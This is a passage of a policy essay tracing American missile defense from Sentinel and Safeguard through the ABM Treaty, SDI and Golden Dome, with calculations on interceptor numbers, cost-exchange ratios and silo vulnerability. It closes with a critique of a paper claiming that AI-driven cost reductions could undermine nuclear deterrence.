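In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin missile defense against China, a system that became known as Sentinel. Most of the speech argued against deployment. He described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon," in which the Soviets would respond to a heavy American defense by building enough offensive weapons to cancel it, according to the University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*.

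A thin defense looked much more effective against a few simple missiles. McNamara had estimated in 1966 that an attack with 25 Chinese missiles would kill 5 million Americans without a defense and none with one. With 75 missiles, the figures were 10 million and 1 million. If these estimates were right, condition 1, that defenses cannot stop enough weapons, would not have held for China. But China did not test a missile that could reach the continental United States until 1980, and the estimates depended on China not using decoys.

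Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, made the case against Sentinel in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Using only unclassified information, they described how an enemy could cheaply weaken an ABM system with decoys, chaff and high-altitude nuclear explosions. They argued that these methods would work against the thin system as well as a thicker one. The article mattered partly because people without security clearances could follow the argument.

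### The case for building one anyway

Supporters of missile defense had several replies. In 1962 the heads of the Army and Navy argued that a defense would protect cities from accidental launches and from small countries that acquired missiles, and they cited the Cuban crisis. In 1966 a Defense Science Board task force suggested that money for missile defense might buy substantially more deterrence than a further major upgrade of offensive forces. The strategist Donald Brennan, who coined the acronym MAD to mock the idea of mutual assured destruction, said that a government should prefer live Americans to dead Russians.

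McNamara had conceded in 1962 that an imperfect defense would make an attacker less sure of success, and that decoys take up weight a missile could otherwise use for explosive power. Waltz makes a similar point about uncertainty, but uncertainty helps a state trying to deter an attack more than one that wants to strike first. A leaky defense of cities can complicate plans for retaliation, but it cannot make an attacker confident that no warhead will get through.

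Brennan's argument is harder to dismiss, because deterrence may fail, and then even an imperfect defense would save lives. But the argument depends on how the other side responds. If the Soviets had added enough missiles to still inflict the damage they thought necessary, the Americans would have paid for a defense and been about as vulnerable as before. The Soviet government might have balked at the expense, but in 1966 it was already deploying intercontinental missiles faster than American intelligence had forecast the year before.

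Other supporters saw the system as something to bargain with. In Time's *The Missing Card*, a RAND Corporation expert said that in negotiations "you have to have the cards to play." Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, opposed a heavy defense but hoped the thin one would lead to talks.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Sentinel's most effective opponents were the people it was meant to protect. Ten of the 15 areas chosen for its bases were major cities. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a scientist named Mack wrote to local newspapers and officials to learn the exact locations, and found that at least seven of the first ten announced sites were very close to population centers. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets" that would attract Soviet warheads, and residents worried that the interceptors' own nuclear warheads might explode by accident.

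The new secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel in February 1969, and in March President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard. Safeguard used nearly the same equipment, but its first sites would protect Minuteman missile fields in Montana and North Dakota instead of cities. In August the Senate split 50 to 50 on a key vote, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favor of the system.

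Defending missiles makes more sense than defending cities, because the defense can succeed even if most of the missiles are lost. Suppose an attacker sends one warhead at each of 150 silos, and the defender has 100 interceptors that each work 90 percent of the time. The defender can pick 50 silos, fire two interceptors at each warhead aimed at them, and ignore the rest. About 49 or 50 silos survive, which is enough to retaliate. The attacker does not know which silos the defender will protect, so it has to send more warheads to all of them. This defense supports the third condition, that some weapons survive a first strike, and gives the other side less reason to fear for its own ability to retaliate.

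MIRVs defeat this defense too. If the attacker sends ten warheads to each silo, the same 100 interceptors can protect only five silos.

Each Safeguard site relied on a single large radar to control its interceptors, a design kept from Sentinel. One warhead that destroyed the radar could leave the whole site blind. The Army wanted two radars at each site but did not get them.

Spinardi found in the Nixon archives that many people working on Safeguard doubted it. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that one Army analysis expected the first two sites to save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but that its military contribution would be "very slight." Although the parts worked in tests, the system as a whole was poorly designed for the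 attack it would have to face.

### The treaty

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow. Soviet leaders had changed their minds about limiting missile defenses since Glassboro, probably in part because American radars and interceptors were ahead of theirs. Safeguard therefore gave the United States some leverage in the negotiations, although it had little value as a defense.

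The treaty prohibited each country from defending its whole territory against missiles. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Each site had to fit inside a circle of 150-kilometer radius, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. The treaty also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

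The treaty also limited radars, because they take years to build and a country that already had them everywhere could have added interceptors quickly. Any new early warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. Each side would check the other's compliance with its own satellites, and either could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger.

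A protocol signed in July 1974 reduced the limit to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one at the missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

The treaty turned the first of the five conditions from a technical judgment into a legal commitment. The smaller nuclear powers may have benefited most. The United States could have overwhelmed several hundred Soviet interceptors with the MIRVs it was already building. Britain, France and China could not easily have done so, and the treaty limited the number they would face to 100.

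The 1972 treaty limited missile defenses much more strictly than an agreement signed the same day limited offensive weapons. That agreement froze the number of launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States kept installing MIRVs after the treaty had removed one of the main reasons for them, and the Soviet Union soon began installing its own.

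Safeguard's North Dakota site became fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down, and it went out of service in February 1976. The program had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. By then the Soviet Union was deploying missiles with several accurate warheads each, and 100 interceptors behind one vulnerable radar could do little against them. The Soviet Union kept and later modernized its site around Moscow, where Russia still has nuclear-armed interceptors.

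## Missile defense from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

On 23 March 1983, seven years after the Army shut down Safeguard, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." His program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Safeguard had defended missile silos to help the United States retaliate after an attack. Reagan wanted to defend the population so that the country would no longer have to rely on threatening retaliation.

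*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) places SDI in a longer American effort to regain a nuclear lead. Njolstad argues that from the mid-1970s a conservative turn in American politics, growing fear of Soviet forces and new technology revived the idea that only superiority could deter the Soviet Union. Reagan himself seems to have disliked mutual assured destruction on moral grounds, and he offered to share missile defense technology with the Soviet leaders, who did not believe him.

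### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

Decoys defeated earlier systems, which tried to destroy warheads in space or as they fell. SDI's planners hoped to avoid decoys by destroying missiles during the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines are burning. The exhaust is easy to see then, and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys. A large Soviet missile carried ten warheads, so one successful shot could stop all ten.

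The missile spends those minutes near its launch site, often deep inside the attacker's territory, so only a defense based in space could reach missiles anywhere. A satellite can stay above one place only if it orbits about 36,000 kilometers up, far too high for an interceptor to arrive in time. A satellite 300 kilometers up moves at 7.7 kilometers a second and soon passes the launch site.

Suppose an orbiting interceptor can reach any missile within 500 kilometers. When it passes over a launch site, it stays in range for about two minutes of its 90-minute orbit. It covers a circle of about 785,000 square kilometers, while a sphere at its altitude has an area of about 560 million. If the interceptors are spread evenly, the defender needs about 700 in orbit to keep an average of one in range of the launch site.

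If the attacker launches ten missiles together, a defender that wants two shots at each needs 20 interceptors within reach, which requires about 14,000 in orbit. The defender can roughly halve that total by choosing orbits that spend more time over the attacker's latitude.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, got a similar result in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO assumed the same ten missiles and 20 shots and estimated that the defender would need 7,800 satellites, which is 390 in orbit for each one within reach of the missiles.

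In *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), the physicist David Wright shows why an interceptor cannot reach much farther. A modern solid-fuel missile burns for about 180 seconds. Sensors need about 30 seconds to detect it and about 15 more to estimate where it is going. If the defender takes 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, and the interceptor must hit at least five seconds before the missile's engines stop, the interceptor has 100 seconds to reach the missile.

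An interceptor that can travel 500 kilometers in that time needs so much fuel that the whole satellite would weigh about 2.5 tons. Wright calculated that 2,000 such satellites in nearly polar orbits would leave some places with only one interceptor within reach. The defender would need 10,000 satellites to have at least five interceptors within reach everywhere.

The attacker can also leave the defender less time to respond. Wright notes that, according to Defense Department studies, engineers could design long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute, before a defender has had time to make a decision.

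### Beam weapons and Nitze's criteria

A laser would largely solve the problem of reach, because light travels 3,000 kilometers in a hundredth of a second. SDI therefore put much of its early effort into lasers and particle beams.

In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists, published a review of beam weapons. The best chemical lasers had produced a usable beam of a little over 200 kilowatts, and the panel estimated that destroying missiles in the boost phase would take at least 100 times as much power. Excimer lasers fell short by a factor of at least 10,000. Scientists had not yet proved many of the physical principles behind a third type, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The panel concluded that even in the best case, scientists would need ten or more years of intensive research to learn whether beam weapons could work.

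By 1985, Paul Nitze, who had led the team that wrote NSC-68, was advising Reagan on arms control. In a speech that February, he said that the United States should not deploy even an effective defense unless it could survive a direct attack and adding to it cost less than adding the missiles to overcome it. Otherwise, he argued, the Soviet Union would have an incentive to attack the defense or build more missiles. Reagan adopted both criteria as policy that spring.

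By CBO's figures, space-based interceptors are far from meeting Nitze's cost test, which requires a cost-exchange ratio below one. CBO estimated that its 7,800 interceptors would cost $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. If an attacker could build and maintain a missile for $200 million over the same period, the defender would spend about $370 for each dollar the attacker spent. If the interceptors became ten times cheaper, the defender would still spend about $37.

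These ratios apply to missiles launched together from one region. Satellites out of reach of one launch site may be within reach of another, so an attacker that spread its launches widely would lose much of this advantage.

### Brilliant Pebbles

SDI's first plan for space-based interceptors put about ten on each of several hundred large satellites. The Soviets could have opened a gap in the defense by destroying a few of the satellites before launching their missiles. Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, proposed orbiting thousands of small, separate interceptors, which he called Brilliant Pebbles. Each would carry its own sensors and computer so it could find and hit a missile without further instructions.

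Brilliant Pebbles came closer to meeting Nitze's survivability test, because an attacker would have had to destroy many small satellites to open a gap. The SDI office adopted the idea in 1990 and planned to deploy about 4,600 of the satellites. None of the three flight tests between 1990 and 1992 achieved all its goals.

In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up on stopping a full Soviet attack and ordered a smaller system to stop up to 200 warheads, with about 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and Congress cut funding for space-based weapons. In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's defense secretary, announced the end of SDI, and the Pentagon dropped Brilliant Pebbles later that year. The United States had spent about $30 billion in ten years without deploying a defense.

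SDI affected arms negotiations. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their ballistic missiles or even all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Njolstad thinks the renewed American search for superiority probably hastened the end of the Cold War. But Gorbachev's scientific advisers told him that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defense cheaply, and in 1987 he signed a treaty on medium-range missiles without getting limits on SDI.

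### The treaty ends

In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but it persuaded many American politicians that a small, hostile country might soon be able to hit the United States with a missile. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which prohibited a nationwide missile defense. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

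That January, CBO had estimated the cost of a ground-based system at $23 billion to $64 billion through 2015, depending on the number of interceptors, as Boese reported in *Congressional Budget Office Projects Missile Defense Costs*.

The Army began putting interceptors into silos in 2004. It now has 44, with 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California. Nike-Zeus and Safeguard relied on nuclear explosions, but these interceptors release a small vehicle that steers into the warhead and destroys it by collision. The military plans to add 20 of a new type.

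Between 1999 and December 2023, the interceptors hit their targets in 12 of about 20 tests. None of the tests included a realistic attack with several warheads, sophisticated decoys or strikes on the system's radars. The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego argue in War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the military scripted the tests to succeed. They estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion in 2025 dollars on missile defense over seven decades.

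### What a defense can do to a small arsenal

Even an imperfect defense could matter a great deal against a country with only a few missiles. American interceptors have hit 60 percent of the time in tests. At that rate, if crews fire four at each warhead and the misses are independent, the defense would stop about 97 percent of the warheads. Against ten warheads, it would have about a 77 percent chance of stopping them all.

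An American president would probably not accept a 23 percent chance of losing a city in order to attack North Korea without provocation. But North Korea could not count on destroying even one American city. It would have particular trouble using one or two missiles as a warning, because American defenses would probably intercept them. Those defenses might also stop a missile launched by accident.

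Missile defense could also help the United States protect its allies. South Korea has reason to ask whether an American president would risk Los Angeles for Seoul, much as de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris. America's promise to defend South Korea is easier to believe if Los Angeles is likely to survive.

A rich country can also afford a bad cost-exchange ratio against a poor one. The American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. If North Korea spent $2 billion over 20 years on ten missiles, the United States could pay $743 billion for satellites to stop them, or about $37 billion a year. But North Korea could probably find another $2 billion for ten more missiles, and then for ten more after that, and the United States would have to spend another $743 billion each time.

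Decoys would cost North Korea even less. If each of its ten missiles released one warhead and three convincing decoys, the 44 American interceptors would face 40 objects. With little more than one interceptor per object, the defense would miss about four of the ten warheads.

A small attack may also involve many warheads. Lamb and Grego think North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each. An unauthorized launch from a single Russian submarine could include 16 missiles and about 100 warheads.

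Condition 1, that defenses cannot stop enough weapons, therefore depends on the number and quality of the attacker's weapons. It holds easily for Russia. It is less secure for a new nuclear state with a few simple missiles, but such a state can probably make it more secure by adding missiles and decoys.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defense against missile attacks of every kind, from Russia and China as well as smaller countries. The order called for space-based interceptors that could hit missiles in the boost phase. He first called the project Iron Dome for America, after an Israeli defense against short-range rockets, and then renamed it Golden Dome. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and the military would field systems in less than three years.

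That March the American Physical Society had published a study of whether the United States could stop a North Korean attack. It estimated that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 space-based interceptors, about twice CBO's later number. The physicists assumed the missiles' engines would burn for 170 seconds, while CBO assumed three to five minutes, which probably explains part of the difference. The study also found that the existing ground-based system could not reliably stop even a small attack, and that this would probably not change much within 15 years.

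General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs Golden Dome, now puts its cost at $185 billion through 2035. CBO estimated in May 2026 that a system that broadly met the order's requirements would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The space-based interceptors account for more than 60 percent of that. Each would last only about five years because thin air at that altitude gradually drags it down, so the military would have to launch about 30,000 over the 20 years to keep 7,800 in orbit.

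Cheaper rockets would lower the cost of the interceptors very little. CBO assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, well below today's prices, and launches still came to less than 5 percent of that cost.

The two estimates describe different systems. CBO noted that the official figure covers a shorter period, and that the Pentagon may plan to build less or pay for some of the system from other budgets. Guetlein said that outside analysts "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out," according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But CBO had little choice, because the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

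Even CBO's system would not do what Trump asked for. CBO expected that it could engage a full attack by a country like North Korea, but Russia or China could overwhelm it with the missiles they already have.

In September 2026 Guetlein described a more modest first stage, which the Pentagon wants working by the summer of 2028. It will connect mostly existing systems to defend against an attack by a small nuclear state or a surprise strike on American leaders. Protecting leaders resembles Safeguard's defense of silos because it helps ensure that someone can order retaliation. It should also worry Russia and China less than defending every city would. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers.

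The Pentagon has not decided whether to build the space-based interceptors. Guetlein told Congress in April that the technology existed but that nobody knew whether the military could produce it affordably in large numbers. He said he would not go ahead if it could not, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

The Space Force is holding a contest with up to $3.2 billion in prizes. In August, Guetlein announced that all 12 companies had passed the first round of ground tests. But by the end of November, officials had cut five of them from parts of the contest because of how they performed in that round, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the software competition but can still build hardware.

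In 2025 Booz Allen Hamilton proposed Brilliant Swarms, a system of up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each. Wright calculated that the part that homes in on the missile would weigh about 95 kilograms with its fuel, not counting the rocket that carries it there. Booz Allen later lost its place in the group building the technology to launch interceptors from spacecraft. The remaining companies are due to begin flight tests in 2027.

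Money is the more immediate problem. Congress gave the program nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the program office has already committed all of it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in a separate bill that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes, and only $398 million in the regular budget. According to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, the separate bill seemed to have reached a dead end by early December, and Democrats take control of Congress in January.

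Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion for Golden Dome in November and asked for an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the budget delay did not concern her. Guetlein had warned in August that uncertainty over 2027 funding put the program at risk.

### Why recent wars are a poor guide

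Supporters of missile defense often point to Israel. Its Iron Dome has reportedly stopped about 90 percent of the rockets it tried to intercept. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days, and Israeli officials said their defenses, with American help, stopped more than 80 percent.

Those defenses saved many lives, but, as with the defenses against V-1s over London, their success rate would be too low against nuclear weapons. The Iranian missiles that got through killed about 30 people, but they would have destroyed the country if they had carried nuclear warheads. Iron Dome's operators can also ignore a rocket heading for an empty field, which would be much riskier if it might carry a nuclear warhead.

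Long-range missiles are also harder to hit. An intercontinental warhead arrives at about seven kilometers a second, roughly twice as fast as one fired from Iran at Israel and many times as fast as a short-range rocket. The faster the warhead, the less time the interceptor has and the smaller the area it can protect. The continental United States is more than 300 times the size of Israel. Lamb and Grego write that the American regional systems would need a decade or more of upgrades and testing before they could defend the country against even a limited intercontinental attack.

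Wartime claims about interception rates also deserve some suspicion. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot missiles had stopped 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds they engaged. The Army later lowered its own estimates considerably, and some independent analysts concluded that the Patriots had destroyed almost none.

### How Russia and China have responded

When the United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001, Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia could therefore keep those warheads, which made missile defense difficult.

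In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons as a reply to the American withdrawal. The Avangard maneuvers as it glides through the upper atmosphere, so defenders cannot easily predict its path. The Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around defenses at low altitude, and the Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo. Wright also mentions the Yars-M, a newer missile that reportedly gives each warhead its own small engine so the warheads can separate sooner.

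Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads, so it did not need these weapons to get past 44 interceptors. Putin may have worried about what the United States would build later, or he may have wanted to impress Russian voters two weeks before an election. Either way, the American system could give him a reason, or an excuse, for new weapons without threatening Russia's deterrent.

The American defense was a more serious problem for China, which still relied on its 20 or so silo-based missiles when the first interceptors arrived in 2004. China has since put multiple warheads on some of them. In 2021 it tested a glide vehicle that traveled most of the way around the world. Such a vehicle could approach the United States from the south, away from the main American radars.

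The timing makes it hard to say how much of China's larger buildup is a response to missile defense. China began building its new silo fields around 2020, well after the United States deployed its ground-based interceptors and several years before it announced Golden Dome. Chinese planners may have expected American defenses to grow, but more accurate American weapons gave them another reason to build.

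In May 2025 Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement. The Congressional Budget Office thought that both countries might enlarge their arsenals to be sure of overwhelming the system, even though they could already do so. It thought that smaller adversaries might add missiles or better decoys.

Russia and China could also attack the satellites. China destroyed one of its own with a missile in 2007, and Russia did the same in 2021. An interceptor in low orbit follows a predictable path, so a country could shoot down a few interceptors with small missiles and launch its long-range missiles through the gap. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to place in orbit. The radiation from one nuclear explosion there could disable many satellites in low orbit within weeks, and a defense that relied on thousands of them would then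 fail Nitze's test of survivability.

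## Whether a first strike could disarm a nuclear rival

A missile defense that Russia could easily overwhelm might still stop the few missiles Russia had left after a surprise attack. The 44 American interceptors are enough to fire four at each of 11 warheads. A country that could destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons on the ground would therefore need only a modest defense against the rest. Whether any country could destroy that many depends on the third of the five conditions, that some weapons survive.

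For much of the Cold War, it seemed easy for a state to protect its nuclear missiles from a first strike by putting them in silos, on trucks or in submarines. Green, Lieber and Press disagree, and their books are among several since 2020 that dispute the theory of the nuclear revolution, according to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023).

### Hitting a silo

A silo is a reinforced shaft with a heavy door over the missile. Satellites can photograph it, so its owner cannot hide it and has to make it strong. The lethal radius is the distance within which a particular warhead destroys a particular silo. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius within which half of the warheads aimed at a point land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is

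kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²).

A warhead has a one-half chance of destroying its target when its lethal radius equals its circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of warheads are expected to land. With a lethal radius of 200 meters and a CEP of 180 meters, the chance is about 57 percent. If engineers reduce the CEP to 90 meters, it rises to about 97 percent.

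A bigger bomb is a much less efficient way to get the same improvement, since doubling the lethal radius takes about eight times the yield. Similarly, the silo's owner has to make it withstand about eight times the pressure to halve that radius.

The next table shows what would happen to 100 silos if the attacking warheads had a lethal radius of 200 meters and 80 percent of them worked, the rate NRDC assumed in its simulations.

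| CEP (meters) | Silos left after two warheads each | Silos left after four warheads each | Chance that four each destroy all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 29 | 8.5 | 0.01% |
| 90 | 5 | 0.3 | 77% |
| 60 | 4 | 0.2 | 85% |

Improving the CEP from 90 meters to 60 helps little, because at 90 meters nearly all the silos that survive do so because the warheads aimed at them malfunctioned. The table also assumes that warheads fail independently. In practice, debris from one explosion can destroy the next warhead heading for the same silo, an effect strategists call fratricide.

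In the late 1970s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy their missile silos. The largest Soviet missile, which NATO called the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, so 308 of these missiles had enough warheads to aim nearly three at each of the 1,054 American silos. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, pointed out that the Soviets would also have to destroy the American bombers. Soviet submarines near the coast could hit bomber bases in under 15 minutes, but only the land-based missiles were accurate enough to destroy silos, and they took about 30 minutes to arrive.

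If the Soviets launched their land-based and submarine missiles at the same time, the United States would have about 15 minutes to fire its own missiles after the first explosions on its soil. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, American bombers would have time to take off. Neither plan would destroy the American submarines at sea.

### Tracking Soviet submarines

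The Soviet Union could not count on its submarines to the same degree. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States had been much better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most experts believed. Ross (2015), *Article Review 41*, reviews the main programs. The Navy laid a network of underwater microphones, the Sound Surveillance System, and later added ships that towed long lines of them. The Navy and the National Security Agency also intercepted Soviet signals.

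Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and those heading for the Atlantic had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Once American microphones on the seabed had detected one, an American attack submarine could follow it. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic for 44 days without the Soviet crew noticing.

The Soviets responded with submarine-launched missiles that could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast, where ships and planes could protect the submarines. In *Variable MADness* (2025), Long argues that the submarines remained vulnerable even there, because the Soviet Union built only a few quiet ones, and late.

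This evidence shows that the United States could often find Soviet submarines, but not that it could have sunk all of them within the same hour while also destroying the silos and bombers. Long and Green do not claim that it could. Ross expected critics to object to how often Long and Green used words such as "likely" and "could have" to describe American abilities. Much of the record is still secret.

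Long also cites archives and later testimony showing that by the early 1980s Soviet leaders were acutely afraid of losing their ability to retaliate. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was spending 16 to 18 percent of its output on defense, probably at least twice the American share. Long concludes that mutual assured destruction lasts only as long as both rivals can keep up in the arms race.

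A reader who commented on Long's essay objected that the Soviet Union could easily have kept its ability to retaliate, but wanted to match the United States, which was much harder. The reader is probably right about the cost, since a force that only had to hit some American cities would have been far smaller than the one the Soviets built. But the Soviets built the larger force and still worried about whether it would survive. A country that doubts its weapons would survive has a reason to fire them at the first warning, even if the doubt is mistaken.

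Mobile missiles on land were also hard to find. In 1991 American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties to stop Iraq from launching Scuds, but never confirmed destroying a mobile launcher. Satellites and drones have improved much since then, but Iraq was easier to search than Russia or China would be, because it was much smaller and had lost control of its airspace.

### A surprise attack on Russia

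After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia kept most of its submarines in port and let its early warning system decay. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Lieber and Press argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy and might be able to disarm Russia or China with a first strike.

Lieber and Press modeled an American attack that assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 Russian targets, an average of 3.6 each. They assumed that the attack came on an ordinary day in peacetime, with Russia's submarines at their piers, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in their garrisons, and that Russia would not launch anything before the first American warheads landed. Under these assumptions, the attack had a good chance of destroying every long-range Russian weapon, even if the American warheads were 20 percent less accurate than expected or only 70 percent reliable. They wrote that an attack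 on an alerted Russian force would probably still fail.

*Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), published on a website about Russian forces, objected that Russia's decline was more complicated than this. It said that Russian bombers had taken part in four major exercises in 2005 and were probably not much more vulnerable at two bases than they had been at four.

Three scholars replied in a set of letters, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School argued that the result followed from the model's assumptions. If Russia is assumed to be unable to launch before the warheads land, and all its forces are assumed to be in known locations, the modeled attack is bound to succeed.

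Wirtz also noted that the opportunity and the motive for a first strike would rarely occur together. In peacetime an American president would have no reason to take that risk. A crisis might give him one, but Russia could then move a few mobile missiles out of their garrisons and send submarines to sea. The main exception would be a crisis in which Russian leaders delayed these steps to avoid looking provocative.

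Even a successful attack would have been a catastrophe. Wirtz cited a 1980s study estimating that the immediate effects of an attack on Soviet nuclear forces with 4,108 warheads would kill or injure 25 to 54 million people. He thought the smaller attack in the 2006 model would come near the low end of that range. A companion study estimated that Soviet retaliation with 100 one-megaton warheads could kill 25 to 66 million Americans.

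The United States would also have used up nearly all its own long-range weapons. Wirtz warned that until it rebuilt them, the country might be weaker than China, France or Britain, and that one of those three might be tempted to attack American submarines as they returned to port.

Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp argued for the purest form of minimal deterrence, in which one accurate weapon the enemy cannot destroy is enough to deter an attack. He therefore predicted that neither Russia nor China would do much to close the gap with the United States. Lieber and Press replied that Putin had already promised to spend more in response to American plans, and that China had even less reason to trust the United States. China's later buildup fits their prediction better than Sauer's, though better American weapons were probably only one cause.

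Lieber and Press also replied that none of the letters disputed that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. This was unfair to Wirtz, who had disputed the assumptions behind that finding. Their model is useful evidence that a badly neglected arsenal can become vulnerable, a problem Russia could correct with a few patrols. It is much weaker evidence about whether a president would have believed its result.

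China has faced a similar doubt for longer. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modeled attacks on China's forces and argued that China has relied on the attacker's uncertainty about the result rather than on an assured ability to retaliate.

### Smaller warheads and fewer deaths

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press calculated that the chance of a warhead from an American land-based missile destroying a hardened silo rose from 54 percent in 1985 to 74 percent in 2017. For a warhead from a submarine's missile, the chance rose from 9 percent to 80 percent. Planners could also reassign working missiles to replace ones that failed at launch, which reduces the problem in the last rows of the table.

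An accurate warhead can also be small, and if it explodes high enough, it causes little fallout. An attack on silos might then kill thousands of people instead of millions. A leader would find such a first strike less horrifying, and so might be more willing to consider it.

Lieber and Press also questioned further arms reductions. Halving an arsenal leaves an attacker half as many targets, so treaty cuts and more accurate weapons can together make a force vulnerable. They recommended keeping several kinds of retaliatory weapons in case a rival learned to defeat one of them.

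Accuracy does not help against a weapon the attacker cannot locate. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty with Russia, argued in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that sensors everywhere, combined with computer analysis of their data, might let a country reliably detect mobile missiles and submarines.

U.S. policy has long included damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer reach American cities, even if some survive. Supporters also argue that damage limitation, like missile defense, makes U.S. promises to allies more believable.

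In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter examined the U.S. policy of seeking the ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. They expected China to add enough weapons to cancel most of what the United States could gain, and they expected the attempt to worsen relations and increase the pressure to escalate in a crisis. They recommended that the United States give up the policy. Their argument is strongest if China can afford to respond, and the size of its new silo fields suggests that it can. A poor country such as North Korea would have more trouble doing so.

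### What AI-assisted engineering might change

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington policy institute, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) that a large lead in artificial intelligence could let one country disarm the others. He writes that the attacker must prevent a launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, and intercept whatever is left. Its leaders must also be willing to use nuclear weapons.

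Pimpale thinks that tracking a rival's submarines and missile trucks and shooting down its missiles has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He expects AI to take over most aerospace engineering and office work by the mid-2030s and cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to find the trucks and look for submarine wakes, drones to follow the submarines underwater, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

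His argument centers on the cost-exchange ratio. In his example, AI cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. This is a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold one would only make the two weapons cost the same.

The evidence for even a tenfold cost reduction is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI eliminated all of that spending, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

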